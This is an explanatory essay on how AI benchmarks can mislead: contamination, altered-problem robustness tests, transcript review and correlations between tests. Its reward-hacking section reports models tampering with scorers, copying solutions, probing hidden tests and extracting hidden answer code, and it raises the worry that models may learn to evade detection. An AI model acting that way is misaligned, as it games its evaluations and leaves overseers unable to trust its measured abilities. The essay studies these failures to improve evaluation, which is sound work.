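These answers are strong evidence that the models had seen the material, but they don't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it doesn't estimate the gain in points or how many of the 500 problems each model remembered. A model that can't recite a fix may still benefit from having seen it, so failing to find contamination this way is weaker evidence than finding it. This limits what can be concluded about SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model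 produced a complete fix word for word. Altering the questions so that a remembered answer no longer fits tests more directly whether a model depends on memory.

### High scores without doing the task

A model with tools may get a high score by changing the scoring program or by finding a finished solution that the evaluator left within reach. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes both, on tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the problem is particularly acute for agents because they can often write and run code or use the internet. Multiple-choice tests without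 tools offer far fewer opportunities to cheat.

Evaluators can check whether a model edited the test files, run extra tests the model never had access to, or have another model judge whether it cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these methods on programming problems that made cheating easy. The model judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly.

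A model's reasoning often includes a rationale for cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72% of the reward-hacking episodes. An evaluator who looked only for these rationales would have missed the other 28%.

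Detecting the cheating doesn't settle how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to these attempts:

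| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how a time horizon is calculated. An evaluator fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

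*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Failures on long tasks are what hold *h* down. If the evaluator turns many of them into successes, little evidence remains of where the curve falls below one half, and *h* can move far beyond the longest task in the test.

Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably underestimates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes overestimates it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

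METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness, and it thought the wording of prompts and task instructions could also affect that rate. Another laboratory that followed METR's rules might well get 11.3 hours again, but the choice of rules would be just as debatable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks.

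METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so this outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan compared their rates of reward hacking in late 2026, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays the results from a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

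The difference between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be chance, but the order at the top is less certain. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran the scenarios several times or gave partial scores. Repeating a scenario reveals little about how a model would behave in a different one. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could have a true cheating rate of up to about 11%, because a model with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of never cheating in 25 scenarios (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05).

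These rates also can't be used to correct benchmark scores. A model that cheats in most scenarios built to study cheating may have few opportunities to cheat on an ordinary benchmark, or its attempts may fail.

Astra's low rate came only months after METR found so much cheating by Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem, or Gray Swan's scenarios may elicit less cheating than METR's tasks do. METR had also raised the more worrying possibility that future models with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection, and it had already seen Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A low measured rate is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator would have noticed the cheating.

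### Reading the transcripts of CORE-Bench

Many faults in a test come to light only when models become good at it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went back to the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard after an agent had scored close to 100%. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent is given the code and data behind a scientific paper and must report particular results. To do this, it has to install the right software, run the code and find the right number in the output.

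The researchers examined the transcripts, which record an agent's messages, its commands and their output. Language models screened the transcripts first, and people then read the flagged cases and all the failures. They checked whether the agent had in fact solved the task in each failure and whether it had run the right analysis in each success. They also looked for tasks where an agent could read the answer from an existing file.

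One check found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and problems that were impossible to solve. Another found that 20 tasks allowed shortcuts. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose many of these faults.

A faulty benchmark can produce a reasonable score by accident, because unfair failures and undeserved passes can cancel out. At least 20 of the original 45 tasks were faulty. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent scored 100% on the new version, and several others missed only one task, so the conclusion that the best agents could do this kind of work still held.

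A small randomised experiment also suggests that the ability is useful. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. They took about 2.1 times as long when working alone. The agent needed no human help after the initial setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. The experiment had no verified answers, so it is much better evidence of speed than of correctness.

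Transcripts can also reveal differences behind equal scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In one harness, many failures across models came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity. In the other, agents more often ran out of time while trying to repair the software. A user could fix the second problem, but not the first, by supplying a working software environment.

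In one failed run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find its data, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had picked the right number, the grader would have recorded a successful reproduction that never took place. Asking agents how sure they are wouldn't reliably catch such cases. In repeated runs, five agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing.

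Reading transcripts has limits too. Reviewers have to decide what to look for, language models make mistakes when they screen, and some faults appear only with particular agents. Nadgir and colleagues ran into the last problem when they built a second set of tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. A first review cut a pool of 30 tasks to 24. They then found more errors by examining the failures in 12 further runs, and removed another five tasks. Looking for faults only among failures tends to raise scores, because it leaves in the tasks that agents passed undeservedly. The near-perfect results on the remaining 19 tasks may therefore be slightly too high.

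## Does the ability survive when the problem is altered?

Even a test with sound questions and no cheating measures success only on the questions it contains. If a model has the ability its developer claims, small changes to those questions shouldn't affect its score much. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes tasks that models plainly fail from tasks where they seem to do well but their performance is unstable.

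Scores usually fall when researchers alter the questions, sometimes by one point and sometimes by fifty. The cause is often unclear. The model may have memorised the original questions, but the altered ones may also be harder, ambiguous, or in a format the model handles badly.

### Five ways to alter one problem

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 19 |
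| New names | Omar buys 4 boxes of 6 candles and gives 5 candles to his aunt. How many candles does he have left? | 19 |
| New numbers | Mina buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 47 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Mina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. Three of the pencils are shorter than the rest. She gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 19 |
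| Scrambled formatting | aniM syub 4 sexob fo 6 slicnep dna sevig 5 slicnep ot reh .rehtorb woH ynam slicnep seod ehs evah ?tfel | 19 |
| Changed premise | Mina buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils from each box to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 4 |

New names should make no difference to a competent solver, and new numbers should make little difference if they are about as easy to work with. The sentence about short pencils shouldn't matter, although pupils learn that school problems rarely include useless information, so even a good solver might hesitate. Someone who knows that each word is spelled backwards can recover the original problem, but this takes extra work and adds another chance to make a mistake.

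Unlike the other alterations, the changed premise should change the answer. A solver that still answers 19 has overlooked "from each box", perhaps because it memorized the original problem. Robustness tests need some versions like this, because a program that always printed 19 would pass the versions with new names, an irrelevant sentence and scrambled formatting.

### Counting the problems that break

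The best way to measure the effect of an alteration is to give the model both versions of every problem and count the pairs where the result changes. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 pairs and solves 40 problems only in the original version and 25 only in the altered version. It solves 15 fewer problems after the alteration, so its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 935 pairs where the result stayed the same, because they say nothing about which version is harder. If the alteration had no effect, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to go either way. With *b* problems broken and *c* newly solved,

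z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 15 / √65 = 1.86,

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. A stricter version of the test, with a correction for small counts, gives 0.08. The drop is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

The net drop alone isn't enough to judge significance. If 400 problems had broken and 385 had become solvable, accuracy would also have fallen by 1.5 points, but z would be only 0.5. If 15 had broken and none had become solvable, the drop would be the same, but chance would be a very poor explanation for it.

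Pairing also makes the measurement more precise, because a problem that is hard in both versions no longer adds noise. If the model solved 90% of the originals, the standard error of the 1.5-point drop would be about 1.4 points if the two versions were treated as separate tests, and about 0.8 points with pairing.

### School arithmetic since 2024

Many studies of altered problems start from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that developers long used as a standard test. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems that matched GSM8K in features such as the number of steps and how often humans solved them. Several families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Because the sets were matched in difficulty, memorisation is a likely explanation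 for the lower scores. But each new problem was not paired with a particular GSM8K problem, so the researchers could compare only average scores.

GSM-Symbolic, which a team at Apple published the same year, solved the pairing problem with templates. In one template, a cook peels *a* pieces of food per minute and sautés *b* pieces in *t* minutes, and the question is how long she takes to peel and sauté *n* pieces. The answer is *n*/*a* + (*n*/*b*) × *t*. Software fills in the name, the food and the numbers, and checks that the divisions leave no remainder.

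*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that scores fell by up to 15% when researchers changed only names and numbers, and by up to 65% when they inserted an irrelevant clause. These are the largest drops for any model in the study, so they show little about the typical model. The models are also now old.

Kutakh repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Haiku solved them by reasoning in words, by writing one program, or by writing and running code step by step. The last column shows the results of McNemar's test on his counts.

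| Method | Original | Altered | Broke | Newly solved | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 | 0.007 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 | 0.011 |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 | 0.020 |

Accuracy for reasoning in words fell by 1.3 points, far less than the worst drops of 2024, but the error rate still rose noticeably, from 2.1% to 3.4%. Kutakh found no significant difference between the three methods.

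The p-values in the table are too small because they assume 1,000 independent pairs. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, so each original appears in about ten pairs, and a single awkward problem can count many times. When Haiku wrote one program, it failed nine of the 11 altered versions of a problem about corn and cannoli, though it solved the original almost every time. Without those nine failures, 22 pairs would have gone from solved to failed and 14 from failed to solved, and p would rise to 0.18. Treating each template as a single unit would be safer.

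The corn problem is also ambiguous. Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he just bought, or 240 if it means the 100 he now has. Kutakh attributes the failures to code being too rigid, but a model could also have memorized which reading the published answer uses and then had to guess on the altered versions.

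Another of his examples looks like an error in the answer key. Pat is filling a 111-foot flower bed with flowers that grow 12 inches wide and need 1.5 feet between them. She owns 17 flowers, and more cost $6 each. The key gives $342, which allows 1.5 feet per flower and ignores the flower's width. Haiku got about $162 every time with every method. Allowing 2.5 feet per flower gives that cost, because 44 flowers fit and Pat needs to buy 27. Kutakh sees Haiku's answer as a failure of understanding, but it is much more sensible than the key's and only slightly off, because the last flower needs no gap after it.

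The experiment can at least test whether bad arithmetic causes the drop. On an older set of problems with much larger numbers, models that reasoned in words lost about 70% of their accuracy, while models that used a program for the calculations lost only 14.3%. Arithmetic evidently caused most of the loss for the models that reasoned in words. Haiku's drop didn't shrink when it used code, so arithmetic probably wasn't its main problem.

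Memorisation could make the drop look too small. GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku's training data ended in February 2025, so that data may include the altered problems as well as the originals.

### Competition problems in disguise

School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about frontier models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and disguises their text in 13 ways. Some disguises change words, such as swapping terms for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Others reverse the word order, mix two problems letter by letter, or write the text into a grid in a zigzag.

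The mathematics and the answer never change. The prompt explains how to undo each disguise (except for one that merely inserts "not not" before some words), and the researchers confirmed with software that the original text can be recovered exactly. These are the average drops in accuracy for five of the eight models:

| Model | Weights | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 8% |
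| Claude 4.6 Opus | Closed | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | Open | 53% |

Claude's and Nemotron's scores dropped by almost the same amount, but for quite different reasons. Claude refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals still leave a customer without an answer, but they aren't evidence that Claude is bad at mathematics. Scoring only the problems Claude answered wouldn't fix the comparison, because their text was probably less scrambled.

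The open models did attempt the disguised problems. They did fairly well when the disguise changed words but often failed when it broke words into letters. Models process text as tokens, which usually contain several letters, so rearranging single letters is unusually hard for them. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts.

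These low scores are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, because a model that can't recover the question can't attempt the mathematics. Testing separately whether the model can write out the original text would show how often this happened. Golikov and colleagues call the disguises trivial for humans with pen and paper, but they report no human results.

The limit on answer length also complicates the comparison. The researchers cut off any answer that reached 32,000 tokens and counted it as wrong. On one disguise, in which the text runs around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron used 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. Some of those answers probably hit the limit, though Nemotron might well have failed with a higher limit too.

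The researchers also tested reasoning without any decoding by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first, while the closed models were less affected. The open models' decline is more persuasive evidence of fragility because neither the wording nor the mathematics of the final problem had changed.

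The difference between open and closed models may have little to do with whether the weights are public. The open models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and none was among the largest open models available in 2026. A fair test would compare open and closed models of similar general ability.

### Average and worst-case robustness

Evaluators usually pick altered versions of a problem at random, which measures a model's average performance. A user may instead need to know whether any reasonable version would make the model fail. The two can differ greatly. If a model has an independent 97% chance of solving each version of a problem, its average is 97%, but its chance of solving all of 50 versions is only 0.97^50, or 22%. A model that solves every version of 97% of problems and no version of the rest has the same average, but it is completely reliable on those 97%.

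Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the hard versions directly. Their method needs access to a model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing text. They first collected activations from 200 versions of a problem that the model had answered correctly. For a new version, they measured how unusual its activations were with the Mahalanobis distance,

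*D* = (**h** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**),

where **h** is the average activation during the new answer, and **μ** and **Σ** are the mean and covariance of the activations from the correct answers. For one Llama model on GSM-Symbolic, an incorrectly answered version had a larger *D* than a correctly answered one 80% of the time.

The search changes one name or number at a time. An estimate that takes little compute and uses only the question narrows down the candidates. The model then answers the remaining ones, and the 16 versions with the largest distances go into the next round. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, median accuracy on the versions the search kept fell to zero after six rounds.

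Qwen-2.5-72B scored 9.0% lower across all the versions the search tried than on the original problems. When Mondorf and colleagues picked the same number of versions at random, the drop was 2.2%. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B dropped 17.6% with the search and 9.7% with random selection. Llama-3.1-70B dropped 2.3% even with the search, but it solved only 42% of the hardest 5% of versions.

Searching for failures exaggerates the failure rate, just as reporting the best of many runs exaggerates ability. The 9.0% is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would experience. It is more useful to someone who expects an adversary to choose the wording, or who can't tolerate any failures.

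The search may also find versions that are actually harder. In the cooking template, the numbers could require 60/10 + (60/20) × 5 = 21 or 180/12 + (180/45) × 19 = 91. The logic is the same, but most people would make more mistakes on the second calculation. Mondorf and colleagues found that versions with moderately large distances mostly produced small arithmetic errors, while the largest distances often came with severe failures of reasoning. Difficult arithmetic can explain the small errors much more easily than the severe ones.

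Training can fix at least part of the weakness. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hard versions of some problems, and its accuracy on versions of other problems rose from 69% to 83%. Training on the easiest of the versions it had failed raised accuracy only to 73%. All seven models are older open models, so their drops in accuracy can't be applied to current frontier models, whose activations outsiders usually can't see.

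Experts can look for weaknesses without this access. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, proposed a competition to predict which models solve olympiad mathematics problems robustly. Mathematicians helped write alterations that exploit conventions or unstated assumptions while keeping the answer the same. Other versions leave out a necessary premise, so the correct response is that the problem has no solution. The proposal gives these examples, each from a single problem:

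| Model | Alteration | Original | Altered | p, if 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert edit, same answer | 70% | 20% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrasing | 100% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5 | New subject, same mathematics | 60% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5 | Missing premise | 100% | 10% | 0.0001 |

The p-values in the last column are calculated from the percentages and assume ten attempts per version, which is probably right because every percentage is a multiple of ten. If so, only the drop for the missing premise is clearly larger than chance would produce. Štefánik and colleagues also chose these examples to show that alterations can mislead models, so even the smaller p-values overstate the evidence. The table makes it plausible that strong models have weak spots, but it can't show how common they are.

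The sharp drop in performance when a premise is missing is harder to dismiss, though it may reflect a tendency to always give an answer more than weak mathematical ability. Competition problems nearly always have solutions. Telling the model in advance that some problems may be unsolvable would help separate the two explanations.

### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Another way to alter a problem is to make it longer without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and concluded that the reasoning models of the time failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. The paper drew immediate criticism.

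In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had to write out every move, with up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt. Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although most had plenty left.

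Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, saw the puzzles as trick questions that could be made long enough to exceed any model's output limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, calculated that at about ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi needs some 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13. Claude and DeepSeek R1, limited to 64,000 tokens, therefore couldn't have written out the answer for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks.

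Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the token limit can't explain the failures there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests the models chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some unfinished lists. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, models typically made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves. Other researchers later reran the puzzle and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks.

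A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that the model reasons differently about large puzzles. Suppose it gets each move right with the same probability, about 99.7%, and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

A constant chance of error on each move can produce a steep fall in the success rate as the puzzle grows, but it doesn't fit all the results. A model that made its first mistake after about 40 moves on average would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 46% of the time, and Claude almost always solved it. The models apparently became less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, which is better evidence of a real weakness than the steep fall in the success rate.

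The River Crossing puzzle had a more serious fault. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so the original paper had marked models wrong on puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They noted that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and Lawsen's objection doesn't affect that result. They suspect that the puzzle appears less often on the web than the Tower of Hanoi, so the models had less to learn from.

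Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. He took this as evidence that the models understood the puzzle and had failed only at writing out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues object to testing models with code because the program is well known and probably in the training data.

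Both criticisms are sound, because the two tests measure different abilities. Writing a famous program requires little new reasoning, and listing 255 moves mainly requires care. In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution procedure, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps, not discovering them. The result should worry a developer who claims that a model can follow long procedures without tools, but it matters much less for a claim about writing software. The models in the paper are also long out of date, so we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from the sizes at which they failed.

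### Finding the cause of a drop

Researchers can separate most of the explanations for a drop by adding a few comparisons:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run the original problems twice | The two runs differ as much as the two versions do |
| Memorisation | Alter both published and unpublished problems | Only the published problems show a drop |
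| Greater difficulty | Give both versions to people | People's scores fall too |
| Ambiguous wording | Have several experts solve the altered version without the key | They disagree with the key or each other |
| Formatting | Ask the model only to restore the original text | It often fails to |
| Output limit or refusal | Count these cases separately | They make up most of the new failures |

Human scores are especially useful when researchers can't write a closely matched problem. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The models did worse on the 2025 problems, but human contestants did better, which suggests that the newer problems were no harder. Memorisation of the 2024 problems is therefore a more likely explanation for the models' lower scores than difficulty, although humans and language models may find different problems hard.

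Half of the AIMO competition's 180 problems have never appeared online, so comparing the two halves can test whether models do worse on altered problems because they memorised the originals. If alterations lower scores as much on the unpublished half as on the other, memory of the originals can't be the main cause. A model could still depend on memory of similar problems, so to count as a competent solver, it would need to do well on both the unpublished problems and their altered versions.

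## Does success on one kind of problem carry over to others?

A model that solves every reworded version of an algebra problem may still be bad at repairing software or reviewing a contract. Models that score high on one test tend to score fairly high on very different tests, but one score only roughly predicts another for any single model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 96% on graduate science questions but completes about one in ten of the hardest professional assignments.

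### Why scores on different tests rise together

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They study this pattern with factor analysis, which starts from a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each test. It estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests are correlated. If one factor explains most of the pattern, a single number per person sums up most of what the tests have in common.

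Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a table of test scores in which each row was an AI model at one effort setting, so one model could fill several rows. The scores came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 of these configurations had results on all 12 tests. Eight tests cover skills such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The other four represent paid work: GDPval, in which models produce professional documents; Terminal-Bench, whose tasks run at a computer's command line; and two tests of conversational agents, one of them in banking.

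Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A dominant dimension follows from this almost automatically. If *p* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the strongest single dimension accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p* = (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 0.81.

Zhu measured 79.4%. Finding one dominant dimension is therefore mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate strongly.

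The study's headline figure, 74.5%, is the first factor's share of the common variation (the variation the tests share with each other) when the analysis extracts three factors. This share depends on the number of factors, and with only one it would be 100% by construction. Zhu's rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one.

A strong first factor could reflect release date rather than a general ability, since newer AI models tend to be better at everything. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together in the same way, because both grow with age. Release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor, so Zhu estimated the trend over time in each test, subtracted it, and repeated the analysis on what was left. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

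The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so release date may explain none of the first factor's dominance or a large part of it. Counting each model only once, instead of once per effort setting, gave a drop of 24.1 points from a higher starting share. Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since newer models may do better on all the tests partly because they are more capable in general. The adjusted result suggests that among models of the same age, those that are strong on one test still tend to be strong on the others.

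### Is professional work a separate ability?

Zhu used two methods to ask whether the four work tests measure something that the other eight don't, and got two answers.

The structural method checks whether the work tests form a separate factor. A factor counted only if it was stronger than those found in a same-sized table of random numbers. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, well short of the 1.57 that random data could reach. Adjusting for release date didn't produce a second factor either. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four work tests grouped together, but the factors correlated so strongly that the grouping looks like a refinement of one general dimension.

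The predictive method hides one test and predicts its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden work scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small but larger than chance would easily produce, so by this method the general average leaves out some information that helps predict the scores.

The two results are compatible. The structural method detects only a strong separate dimension, and 96 rows are few for that, while the predictive method can detect a slight gain in accuracy. The gain isn't specific to professional work, though, because three factors improved predictions for the other eight tests by slightly more. It also appeared with linear methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

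The 77% is probably the more useful number for a buyer, but it still leaves a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation across models. That is accurate enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but often not to choose between two leading models. The 77% may also overstate how well the average predicts, because the other three work tests stayed in the data whenever Zhu hid one. Hiding all four together would be a harder test, and Zhu acknowledges not having run it.

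### Predicting a science score from a software score

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared two tests that have little in common on the surface, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Across 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026, the correlation was 0.72. The best-fitting line is

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

For a model that repairs 80% of the bugs, the line predicts a score of 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points either way, so it runs from 71% to above the maximum possible score. A score of 71% would have been unremarkable for a leading model in early 2025.

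With a correlation of 0.72, knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only about 31% (1 − √(1 − *r*²)). Even a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by only 56%.

Some of the spread is due more to differences in measurement than to differences between the models. Amin took the scores from public sources, mostly the developers themselves, and the tests used different harnesses and effort levels. Raising GPT-5.4's effort setting alone moved it 7.8 points relative to the line. The correlation would probably be higher with cleaner data.

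The developers also differ in ways that noise may not explain. Google's models scored 5.5 points above the line on average and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it, so for a given software score Google's models tended to do better at science. But Anthropic's position changed quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, and Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.4 points above it. Amin reads such swings as evidence of how each company trains its models and distinguishes permanent shifts from reversible ones, but two scores per model can't support that much detail. The slopes for individual developers, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, also rest on only a few releases each.

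The relationship between software and science scores is least useful for comparing the best models. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points, so their software scores were almost no help in telling which was best at science.

### A high correlation doesn't make a model even

Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on a science exam, and 4%, 8% and 12% on a set of legal assignments. The correlation is 1, because each 5-point gain on the exam comes with a 4-point gain on the assignments. Yet all three models do well on the exam and very poorly on the legal work. Correlation doesn't depend on the average score on each test, and neither does Zhu's factor analysis, which first rescales every test to the same average.

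A lower score on a different kind of problem is evidence of poor transfer only if those problems aren't simply harder. A good mathematician may solve every problem in a school textbook and one in ten at an olympiad, using the same ability on both. Surge AI, a company that builds tests for language models, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on the science test GPQA Diamond and 30.7% on GDP.pdf, Surge AI's own test of 100 tasks based on professional documents. The lower score shows that the model is unreliable at the document tasks, but not that its scientific ability failed to transfer, because the document tasks may be harder.

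An index that averages many tests hides this unevenness, and its ranking can depend on which tests it includes. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in office work, and model B scores 70 and 80. B leads with an average of 75 to A's 70. If the index adds two more mathematics tests and each model gets the same mathematics score on them, A leads by 80 to 72.5.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect on 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations. When they added copies of a benchmark and weighted every entry equally, configurations moved by 1.95 places on average. To reduce this movement, they estimate how similar the benchmarks are from their written descriptions and weight each one in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the sum of its similarities to every entry on the list, including itself. Two identical entries that are not similar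 to any others each have a ρ of 2, so together they count as one. With this weighting, the average movement fell to 0.63 places.

Two places out of 354 is a small shift, as one would expect when most tests correlate strongly. The shift matters mainly near the top, where models are often only a point or two apart. Dropping related tests altogether isn't a better solution. Lin and Lin found that a large pool of benchmarks predicted rankings on held-out tests better than a short curated list did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 rather than 0.80.

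### GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for fifth among 202 entries on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, with 61 points each, according to 서. TNW reported that GPT-6 Astra was five points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

The tie hides large gains on some tests and large losses on others. According to TNW, Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and its rating for long knowledge-work tasks rose by about 80 points. Its rating fell by about the same amount on another test, which is weighted towards economically valuable tasks. Astra also did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming in Python, and reasoning over long documents.

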